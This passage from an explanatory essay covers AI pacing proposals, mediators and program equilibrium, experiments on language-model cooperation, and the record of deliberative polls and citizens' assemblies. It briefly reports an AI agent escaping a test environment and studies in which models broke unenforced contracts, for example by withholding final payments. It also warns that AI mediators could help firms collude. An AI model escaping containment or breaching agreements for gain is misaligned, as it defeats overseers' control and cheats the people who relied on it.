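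On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it wants shared rules because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI had paused training of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost".

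OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. He admits, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the score leaves out.

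These statements are warmer than any the mackerel states have made, and the two companies have taken turns revealing real information to each other without a mediator. But neither company has yet made a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge.

| | Dike contract | Popular vote compact | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Ten named households | States with 270 electoral votes | Developers of the most advanced AI, without a list |
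| What they must do | Pay 600 euros | Give their votes to the national winner | Stay below a limit, at a level not yet set |
| Who checks | The notary | Anyone, since the result is public | Not stated |
| If somebody cheats | The money is already with the notary | Courts would have to decide | Not stated |

The gaps matter because a company that hopes to race ahead while its rivals slow down risks nothing by making a vague statement. It would be much less willing to sign a text with every line filled in, since that text would bind it just when its rivals slowed down. Signing would therefore give the others evidence of a company's intentions that a blog post cannot.

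A confidential mediator could help with the first two lines. Each company could state privately which limit it would accept and which rivals would have to join, and find out only whether some combination works. Several of the best language models for this job belong to companies that would be negotiating, so the companies would probably need a model from somebody else.

The last two lines are harder, because a company cannot hand over its restraint in advance. It has to keep the promise every day, out of its rivals' sight, while the reward for breaking it grows. Companies could also keep competing within the agreement on anything its chosen measure doesn't capture. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared freely downloadable models with the same perplexity and found that they still improved 52% as fast as the best freely downloadable models overall. If that pattern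 holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is not certain it does, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

The companies would also have to bargain over the form of the limit. A fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, while a limit on speed keeps everyone in their present order. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that the companies should not police themselves and that regulation has to change their incentives.

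Amodei seems to accept part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human control. A law could supply the inspector and the penalty for every company it covers. Developers in other countries would stay outside it, like the two households that let the other ten pay, unless their governments passed similar laws on condition that the others did.

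## AI agents that carry out agreements on people's behalf

A notary can hold a household's 600 euros until the neighbours have paid, but a country can't deposit a year of reduced fishing with anyone. It could instead let a third party set its catch according to a published rule. An AI delegate could do that job, and the theory behind this kind of delegation is older than today's AI systems.

### Why delegating works where talk fails

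In the earlier example, countries A and B share a fish stock, and each does better by not cutting its catch, whatever the other does. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change their choices, and gives each country 2 if both cut and 1 if neither does. If only one cuts, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

Now a mediator offers to set the catch of any country that asks, and publishes its rule in advance. If both countries ask, it cuts both catches. If only one asks, it leaves that country's catch unchanged.

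| | B does not cut | B cuts on its own | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A does not cut** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A cuts on its own** | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A delegates** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by not cutting and 0 by cutting on its own. If B does anything else, A gets the same from delegating as from not cutting. So delegating is never worse than not cutting, and it is better when the other country delegates too. Both countries delegating is an equilibrium, and no joint change of plan would make both better off.

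A promise cannot do this, because A could still break it and get 3 instead of 2. After delegating, A no longer has that choice.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) developed the general theory of these mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. Tennenholtz works through a similar example in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* and stresses that the mediator must be reliable but cannot force anyone to use it. According to Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, games where all the players are in the same position always have a mediator that makes delegating an equilibrium and gets the group the largest possible total payoff.

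The old failure is still possible, since A gains nothing by delegating if B never will. But even a small chance that B will delegate is enough to make it worthwhile for A. If the paperwork reduces A's payoff by 0.05, A should delegate when B is more than 5% likely to do the same.

When players are in different positions, they also have to agree on which mediator to use. In the dike village, one mediator might charge each upland household nothing, and another might charge each 240 euros. With either mediator, each household does best to delegate if the other nine do. So a mediator can end the free riding, but the households still have their original dispute over how much each should pay.

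### Programs that read one another

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had earlier reached the same result without a mediator. Each player submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

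Comparing programs' text is fragile, because one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs different. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that the two FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so by the theorem the proof exists, and they do.

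Looser conditions can contradict each other or allow more than one outcome. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to copy the other, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. A mediator avoids these problems because it chooses for both players at once.

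Most modern AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network consists of millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent. They propose writing each agent's strategy as ordinary source code, which a language model can read to roughly predict what the agent will do. This suggests that the skippers or the villagers could have a language model negotiate for them, while allowing only a short program that everyone has read to act on the agreement.

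### The CoopEval experiments

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested delegation and three other aids to cooperation in games played by language models. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every model to earn as many points as it could.

One of their four games was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. The others were a public goods game for three players, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by naming slightly less than the other. The researchers changed these games in four ways:

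- With repetition, the same players met again and again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and could see what had happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players met new partners every round and could see each partner's recent record.
- With delegation, each model proposed a mediator with a published rule, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winner.
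- With contracts, each model proposed payments between the players that depended on what they did, and the models voted on the proposals and then accepted or rejected the winner.

A good contract for the prisoner's dilemma would make anyone who defects against a cooperator pay that cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the other player does.

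In the table below, a score of 0 is what players earn when everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population whose users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
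| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, including records of past partners | 0.23 | |
| Delegation to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

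The models cooperated much less when their partners changed, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that a full record of past play is enough, in theory, to sustain cooperation. Part of the difficulty is that a partner who defected in the past may have been cheating or may have been punishing a cheat. The models cooperated even less when they could also see the records of their partner's past partners. This is a bad sign for large groups, where people mostly deal with near-strangers.

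One good mediator proposal was often enough for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to a model-proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The weaker models still lost points by not delegating. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move in its written reasoning but then chose a move at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts were the most effective mechanism. With them, the models were good at creating a surplus, but some let others take most of it. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56.

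### Contracts that AI agents write themselves

Most real agreements are longer and vaguer than a list of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares formal contracts with contracts in ordinary words, using a board game for two AI players. Stepping on a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has a few green ones. Players score points for reaching the far corner and for every chip left over. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but they can break those promises. Without a contract, the players failed to provide 32% of the promised chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

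Under a formal contract, the players talked, a separate model turned their agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each, and both players had to accept the list. Code then moved the chips. Under a natural-language contract, the separate model reread the whole conversation at every step and decided whether the agreement covered that step.

On boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both players finished in 79% of games with a formal contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the two players needed four between them. After agreeing to a formal contract, players proposed an average of three further deals per game, compared with 1.4 after a natural-language one. When they turned down a deal, they usually said the contract made it unnecessary. The vague agreements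 seem to have led players to think they had settled more than they had, a mistake people also make.

When one player could reach the corner alone, formal contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. A stronger player with a good adviser would be unlikely to sign such a contract. Most of the models were older, each played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board only once per contract type.

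Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on longer agreements in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer and a caterer who had to agree on several weeks of deliveries and payments, while ingredient prices changed and food spoiled. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The contracts were fairly efficient when conditions were stable, but in one of the two most volatile settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Overall, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than if there had been no deal. None of the contracts specified what would happen if, say, a delivery fell short.

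The researchers then tested whether the models would keep contracts that nobody enforced. Each model played against a program that kept its side for as long as the model did. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The equivalent for the lowland households would be to skip the road repair once the dike was built. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches.

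Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, because some of their earnings had come from cheating. Sajja and colleagues conclude that an economy of AI agents will need institutional incentives, since the agents' owners may also be happy to profit from a breach.

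### What models playing games can say about people

All of these players were models, and most had instructions to maximise their own score. In the Bonn experiment on AI advice, people who made a single decision in a public goods game gave almost half of their coins when nobody could use AI, while the newer models in CoopEval gave almost nothing. Delegation and contracts would therefore have less room to improve outcomes among people. People also reject good deals out of anger, as the sellers did in the quarrel over the basketball jersey, and GPT-4o's random choices are a poor model of this behaviour.

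People and models can also enforce rules differently, even when they contribute similar amounts. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment first run with people. Seven players could join a group whose members contributed to a public good and could then pay to punish or reward one another. The human players' ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than the people had, 18.7 of 20 tokens against 18.3, but it rewarded far more than it punished, with a ratio of 0.06. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed only 5.4 tokens.

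The other gap is enforcement. CoopEval's mediators always did what they had announced, and its contract payments were automatic. Wyse and colleagues' formal contracts were code that transferred the chips. Ivanov and colleagues explicitly assume that a player cannot pretend to delegate to a mediator and then act alone. These experiments therefore show how agents behave once the commitment problem is solved. The problem returned when Sajja and colleagues left enforcement out.

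Delegation may even weaken people's tendency to keep their promises. Experiments suggest that many people keep their word for its own sake, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. A household that has an agent carry out its side of a bargain, with instructions to save money, removes that restraint, and its neighbours would be right to trust it less.

### What would make a delegate's commitment credible

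Suppose a fishing company's program offers to give up part of the company's quota once its competitors' programs have done so. If the company can rewrite the program at any time, its competitors should not rely on the offer. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that an owner may change code after others have inspected it, and that others often cannot inspect all of it. A sealed chip can prove which program it is running, but researchers have broken into such chips by measuring, for example, how long they take to fetch data from memory. Even with that proof, it is hard to predict what a large neural network will do, which is another argument for giving the final decision to a short program.

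The company must also have no way to act except through its delegate. A delegate that controls the company's quota achieves nothing if the owner can charter a second boat under another name.

Owners will still want an override, with good reason, because a delegate can misread its instructions. But a secret override destroys the commitment. Ivanov and colleagues let players join a mediator for several rounds at a time, and found that the mediator could do more when players joined for longer, though mistakes also last longer that way. One compromise is a public exit that takes effect only after a delay, as with withdrawal from the popular vote compact.

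Others must be able to check what the delegate controls. This is easy for payments and quota transfers, which leave records, but harder for a catch at sea or a training run inside an AI company. An AI system could read every landing receipt in a fishery, but it would still need somebody on the quay to check that the receipts were accurate.

Someone also has to punish breaches, which takes time and money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Automatic penalties avoid the dilemma if members have paid deposits beforehand, but the penalties can't exceed the deposits.

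Finally, people have to be willing to delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which groups of people had to reach a target or risk a loss, much as in the flood game. Groups reached the target more often when the players chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. Players who could revise their agent's program also seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people who played for themselves. But some players ended up with much more than others, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. The review suggests that the inequality may explain this preference. The players trading coloured chips also preferred an adviser to a delegate.

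People seem less bothered by agents handling small sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading belongings on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The trial is weak evidence about whether a skipper would let a program keep the boat in port, because the participants were colleagues at an AI company and a sale is over once the goods change hands.

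### Whether the enforcer needs AI

A sceptic can object that all these arrangements depend on somebody trustworthy with the power to act or punish, and that a group with such a person could have solved its problem without AI. Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator could be a person, such as a retired judge, and the American states wrote their conditional promises into ordinary law.

This is mostly right, but it overstates how much power the enforcer needs. A mediator only has to carry out faithfully the moves that people have delegated to it, whereas a mayor who taxes the village needs authority over people who object. A group is therefore much more likely to find a suitable mediator.

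The usual reply is that AI makes agreements cheaper to write and monitor. Suppose the upland households want to pay the lowland ones to repair the road, a job that costs 1,000 euros and is worth 1,500. Any court would enforce the contract. But a lawyer would charge 600 euros to write it and check the work, which is more than the 500-euro gain, so nobody signs. If an AI system does the lawyer's job for 20 euros, the road gets repaired.

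The evidence so far is mixed. Models reached agreement almost every time, but the contracts they wrote had no fallback terms, and some signatories would have done better without a deal. Sajja and colleagues found that prompting the models to add such terms barely improved the contracts. A group that saves money on lawyers might later spend some of it on disputes.

Cheaper drafting helps most when a court already exists and the deal is too small to be worth a lawyer. The six mackerel states can afford lawyers, and four of them have already written and signed a detailed agreement. But there is no court that all six must obey, and no government has offered to let a neutral body set its catch.

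AI agents would also make it easier for groups to cooperate in ways that harm everyone else, which is why Tewolde and colleagues warn of collusion. In Olson's example, firms all wanted a higher price but could not get it because each kept producing. A mediator that cut output only when every firm had delegated to it would let them raise the price, and their customers would have to pay more.

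## Why recommendations of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are or are not carried out

An agreement among people, or among their AI agents, can only change what those people control. Deliberative bodies usually lack authority, like the ten households that could not get a permit for their dike, because their members can recommend a law but cannot pass one. Governments and companies have run such bodies since the 1990s, so there is a record of whether their recommendations were carried out.

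### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what a population would think if its members had time to study an issue and talk it over. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers telephone a random sample of people and ask for their opinions.
2. They invite members of the sample to a meeting that lasts a day or two.
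3. An advisory committee from all sides of the dispute checks the questionnaire, the briefing papers and the list of speakers. Its members don't have to agree with one another, only to accept that the material is balanced.
4. At the meeting, people alternate between small groups with a moderator and large sessions where they question experts who disagree.
5. They then answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.
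6. The organisers keep in touch for later surveys.

Participants in a deliberative poll fill in the final questionnaire alone and do not draft a joint text, whereas a citizens' assembly usually meets over several weekends and votes on recommendations.

### Opinions and votes a year later

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend they called America in One Room. Another 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending. Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 policy proposals, and by the end their average positions had moved closer on 20 of them. Republican views on the most hardline immigration measures shifted by about 40 percentage points, as did Democratic views on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

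Ten months later, most of this had worn off, and the Dallas participants showed hardly any lasting change in their policy views compared with the people who had stayed at home. But just before the 2020 election, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the stay-at-home group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin's team thinks the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely afterwards, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing.

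A gap of that size calls for some caution. Although the two groups did not come to differ in age, education or party as people dropped out of the surveys, people willing to spend a weekend arguing about politics in Dallas may differ from those who only fill in a form. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin uses a larger event, with a follow-up a year later at the midterm elections, to ask whether automated deliberation could spread such effects to the wider public.

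Fishkin's team does not mind that participants' policy views faded. A deliberative poll is supposed to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that judgement can serve as advice even if participants later forget their reasons. This is a fair defence of the poll as a measurement, but a government that takes a year to act on the advice may find that few participants still hold those views.

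### Majority cycles

Deliberation can also change how people's preferences fit together. Suppose three households vote on whether to build a high dike, a low dike or none.

| Household | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High dike | Low dike | No dike |
| B | Low dike | No dike | High dike |
| C | No dike | High dike | Low dike |

Household C would rather save its money than have any dike, but it likes a low dike least. A and C prefer the high dike to the low one, A and B prefer the low dike to none, and B and C prefer no dike to the high one. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a majority cycle.

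Whoever sets the order of voting then decides the result. If the village first votes between the high and low dikes, the high one wins, then loses to no dike. If it first votes between the low dike and none, the low one wins, then loses to the high one. The option introduced last always wins, and the losers can always ask for another vote.

Now suppose C talks to an engineer and starts to see the choice as more or less protection for more or less money. C still wants no dike, but now prefers the low, cheaper dike to the high one. The low dike then beats the high one with the votes of B and C, and beats no dike with the votes of A and B. The cycle is gone, although no household has changed its first choice.

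Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used 13 issues from nine deliberative polls to test whether deliberation pushes preferences this way. For each issue, they measured the largest share of the sample that any one line fitted.

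That share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention beforehand, and not at all on the three that had received a lot, such as whether Australia should become a republic. It also rose more among people who knew more about the issue at the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points). This is some evidence that people were learning and not merely copying the politicians they liked.

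The biggest gain, from 52% to 80%, came on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, a question close to the dike village's quarrel over shares. Before the weekend, state incentives to share would have beaten every other option in a two-way vote, and afterwards voluntary agreements between towns would have. Participants agreed more about what they were disagreeing about, but on most of the 13 issues their first choices were more scattered at the end than at the start.

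Every issue in these polls had a majority winner both before and after deliberation, so no cycle was seen to disappear. List and colleagues instead infer from simulations that cycles become less likely as more people's preferences fit one line. Even a stable majority doesn't ensure that its decision is carried out. The New Haven participants had no power to make any town share its taxes.

### The Texas electricity polls

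Deliberative polls in Texas informed people who had the power to act on the results. In the mid-1990s, the state's electric utilities had to give their regulator, the Public Utility Commission, plans for meeting future demand, and the law required them to consult the public first. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission wanted scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to become informed. Eight utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, each with about 175 to 250 customers.

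People with the power to act on the results attended the polls. Commissioners answered customers' questions on stage, and utility executives came to listen. Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) describes the commission's chairman, Pat Wood, opening the first poll in Corpus Christi and then watching the small groups through a window. Wood later told a newspaper, "I was not Mr. Tree Hugger", but he came away convinced that many customers wanted renewable energy.

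In Houston, the share of customers who wanted the utility to use more wind and solar power rose from 51% to 76%. But when customers had to choose what their utility should do first, support for renewables often fell. In the Shreveport poll, according to List and colleagues' figures, 69% of people with a clear first choice picked new wind or solar plants before the meeting and 29% did afterwards. The share who picked saving electricity rose from 17% to 51%. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small groups, suspect people realised that renewables could not meet the whole demand and that saving energy was cheap.

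The customers also faced a free-rider problem over cleaner air. A utility can sell renewable power to volunteers at a higher price, or add the cost to every bill. In the four polls that included this question, large numbers of people preferred the second option. Some said in the small groups that a small charge on everyone would buy far more renewable power than volunteers would. The regulator could impose that charge, which no individual customer could do.

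The Texas utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans, and all customers paid for it. When Central Power and Light faced a challenge over a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, it consulted its participants again, more than a year after their meeting, and they still found the charge acceptable. In 1999 the legislature required for-profit electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, Texas had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity.

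How much the polls contributed to this is debatable. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a conference paper from the time, credits the utilities' discovery of what their customers wanted more than any other factor. Lehr and colleagues say it would be "disingenuous" to give the polls all the credit. Texas has a great deal of wind, the technology was improving, and bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. The cautious account is more convincing because it explains why the renewable requirement passed with so little fuss. Still, the poll results surprised both the utilities and the regulators, as the National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also notes. To that extent, the polls solved a knowledge problem, though it concerned customers rather than electricity.

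### Ireland's assemblies

Ireland's ban on abortion was in the constitution, so only a referendum could remove it, and only parliament could call one. When parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly in 2016, it agreed to send the assembly's report on abortion to a committee. The government was to respond to each recommendation, but nobody promised to accept any of them.

In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion and allowing abortion on request in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee backed much of this, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. That December, parliament passed a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Peixoto argues that the assembly mattered most in setting the agenda, and that the policy changed because of an ordinary vote by the whole electorate.

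Abortion was not strictly a collective action failure, because many people opposed the outcome. But politicians had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly gave them evidence that a cross-section of citizens who had studied the question would support a change. An earlier body of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair had done much the same for same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. Parliament never put most of that body's other recommendations to a vote.

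Voters can also reject changes that come out of an assembly. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality. The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly had asked for.

### France's climate convention

France's president promised far more than Ireland's government did. Emmanuel Macron created the Citizens' Convention on Climate in April 2019 in response to the yellow vest protests, and was inspired by Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Macron to receive citizens’ convention members following climate report*. Its 150 randomly chosen members had to work out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2030 in a socially just way. Macron said their proposals would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation.

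Members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. The Connexion's *French President drops climate idea to lower motorway speed* reports that Macron accepted all but three. According to DW, the climate bill contained fewer than half of the proposals by the time it reached parliament. One member told DW they had felt privileged to be picked and now felt let down.

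Analysts differ on how many of the French climate convention's 149 proposals were carried out. *Climate law analysis*, by the climate consultancy Carbone 4, finds that 18 (12%) went through as written, 105 survived in part and 26 disappeared. LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* puts the share implemented at 20% and argues that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. The two figures probably differ because of how each analysis treats proposals that the government changed a little. The convention's members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

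They had also asked for a referendum on two questions. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Climate Convention report* (2019) lists these as adding the fight against climate change to the constitution and making ecocide, the large-scale destruction of the environment, a crime. Neither vote took place. The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording of the constitutional amendment.

Macron's promise had the same weakness as the lowland households' promise to repair the road. He had a lot to gain from making it in April 2019, with protesters in the streets, but keeping it two years later would have meant a fight with airlines, carmakers and many drivers, and nobody could force him to. Delivering what he had promised was also partly up to parliament. The Irish government's promise to respond to recommendations was easier to keep, since it could respond to a recommendation it disliked,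 and anyone could see whether it had responded.

### Uber in Taiwan

vTaiwan, which volunteers and officials set up in Taiwan in 2014, combines online consultation with public meetings. In 2015 it took on Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers in private cars without taxi licences. On Polis, people split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Both groups supported some statements, for example on insurance and fair rules for everyone.

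Officials had agreed to raise the points of broad consensus in a live-streamed meeting with Uber, taxi companies and drivers. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that did not have to be yellow. Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017, after parliament had sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and then worked through car rental companies until further rules pushed its drivers into licensed taxis. The consultation helped settle the rules, but it took fines to make Uber follow them.

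By 2018, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its supporters reported some government action on about 80% of them. But no law obliged ministries to bring it disputes or follow the results, so it depended on the continued interest of a few officials, and ministries used it much less after 2018.

### AI in official deliberation

Governments now use AI in these processes mostly before anyone has to decide. On some online platforms, an automated moderator manages the speaking queue and prompts people who have said little, so organisers can run many small groups at once without hiring a moderator for each. In Engaged California, a state programme whose first subject was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, language models sort thousands of contributions into themes, as they did with residents' long answers in Fort Collins.

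There seems to be no study that compares what governments did after AI-assisted processes with what they did after ordinary ones, so any effect of AI on implementation is a guess. Weinberg suggests that AI could also help at the implementation stage, by matching each recommendation with the laws and decisions that followed and publishing the result. That would have been useful in France, where even the number of recommendations carried out is disputed, but tracking broken promises would not necessarily prevent them.

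A bad summary could make things worse. Weinberg imagines a healthcare consultation in which people are evenly split over whether to fund rural clinics or city hospitals, but the summary reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". A minister who acted on it would face unexpected opposition from half the public, because the summary had hidden the split.

Peixoto thinks larger numbers could help in a different way, because ignoring 50,000 people is riskier for a politician than ignoring 100. This is plausible, but Peixoto also gives a reason to doubt that numbers are enough. Universal background checks for gun buyers have broad support among Americans of both parties, yet Congress has not passed them. Numbers may also impress politicians less as AI makes taking part easier. Ten thousand people who travel to a march show much more commitment than 10,000 who each have a short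 chat with a program, even if all of them are real.

Peixoto would rather see AI help people act on what they have agreed. One idea is a public ledger of contributions, such as phone calls to legislators, that would show conditional cooperators that others are doing their part. Another is a program that identifies the days before a committee vote when pressure would have the most effect. None of these tools exists at scale, and Peixoto expects that the people they threaten could build similar ones first. The UK government already has a program, Parlex, that uses past speeches to predict for officials how members of parliament will react to a proposed policy.

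### Farrell and Han's critique

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy has focused on the wrong kind of politics. Most people form their political views as members of lasting groups, such as churches, unions and parties, which have interests, bargain over them and try to gain power. Much of the research, they think, instead starts from randomly chosen individuals who set aside their interests, exchange reasons and go home. That model suits engineers because it turns politics into the problem of combining many opinions into one good answer.

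Their case depends heavily on repeated dealings. A party that loses an election accepts the result partly because it expects a fair chance of winning the next one. A group that gives way on one issue expects something back on another. A panel that meets a few times and dissolves has nothing to offer later, so it is poorly placed to strike or keep a bargain.

Farrell and Han give the example of ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and other groups in Minnesota. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The coalition could easily have split, but it stayed together, and the next year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate where its allies had a majority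 of one. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings in which people had practised settling their differences, including four hours every other Monday for the organisers alone.

This fits much of the evidence. Players in the commons game did best when they met repeatedly and could scold one another. The 150 members of the French convention had no organisation that could punish Macron for breaking a promise, while Irish campaigners had spent decades building such organisations. But organised groups also cause many solutions to stall. Much of the trouble over mackerel arises because the fleets are lasting groups with interests and power. Olson's argument also suggests that people with a small stake in a problem will rarely organise, and a random sample at least includes some of them. Farrell and Han accept that organised groups can do great damage, and mention the civil associations that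 helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany.

Deliberative democrats have some good answers. They can deny that their method needs disinterested people, since the customers in Texas were discussing their own electricity bills and the advisory committees consisted of rival interests. List and colleagues found that majority cycles became less likely even on issues where people agreed less than before, contrary to the political theorist Ian Shapiro's assumption that deliberation could prevent cycles only by making people agree. Voters in Dallas moved away from their parties' positions on some of the most divisive questions in American politics, which is hard to explain if group loyalty alone determines people's views.

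Defenders of citizen panels can say that nobody proposes to replace parties with randomly selected panels. Farrell and Han themselves say that such panels can supplement ordinary politics, and admit that they draw the contrast more sharply than the real differences warrant. The dispute is older than current AI systems. In 2017 the journal Dædalus printed Shapiro's case against political deliberation alongside Cristina Lafont's democratic case for giving small citizen panels a political use.

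The two sides agree most on what to do next. Peixoto, who takes deliberation seriously, points to the community meetings that Ella Baker organised in the American civil rights movement, where people talked to decide what they would do together. Farrell and Han wonder whether a tool like the Habermas Machine might help an organised coalition find common purpose among its factions. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it looks more likely to produce action than another trial with strangers, because the coalition's members already have a way to act on the result.

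### What predicts action

| Body | Promise beforehand | Who would bear the cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas polls | Utilities must consult customers and report to the regulator | All customers, a little each | Renewable energy in utility plans and a 1999 law |
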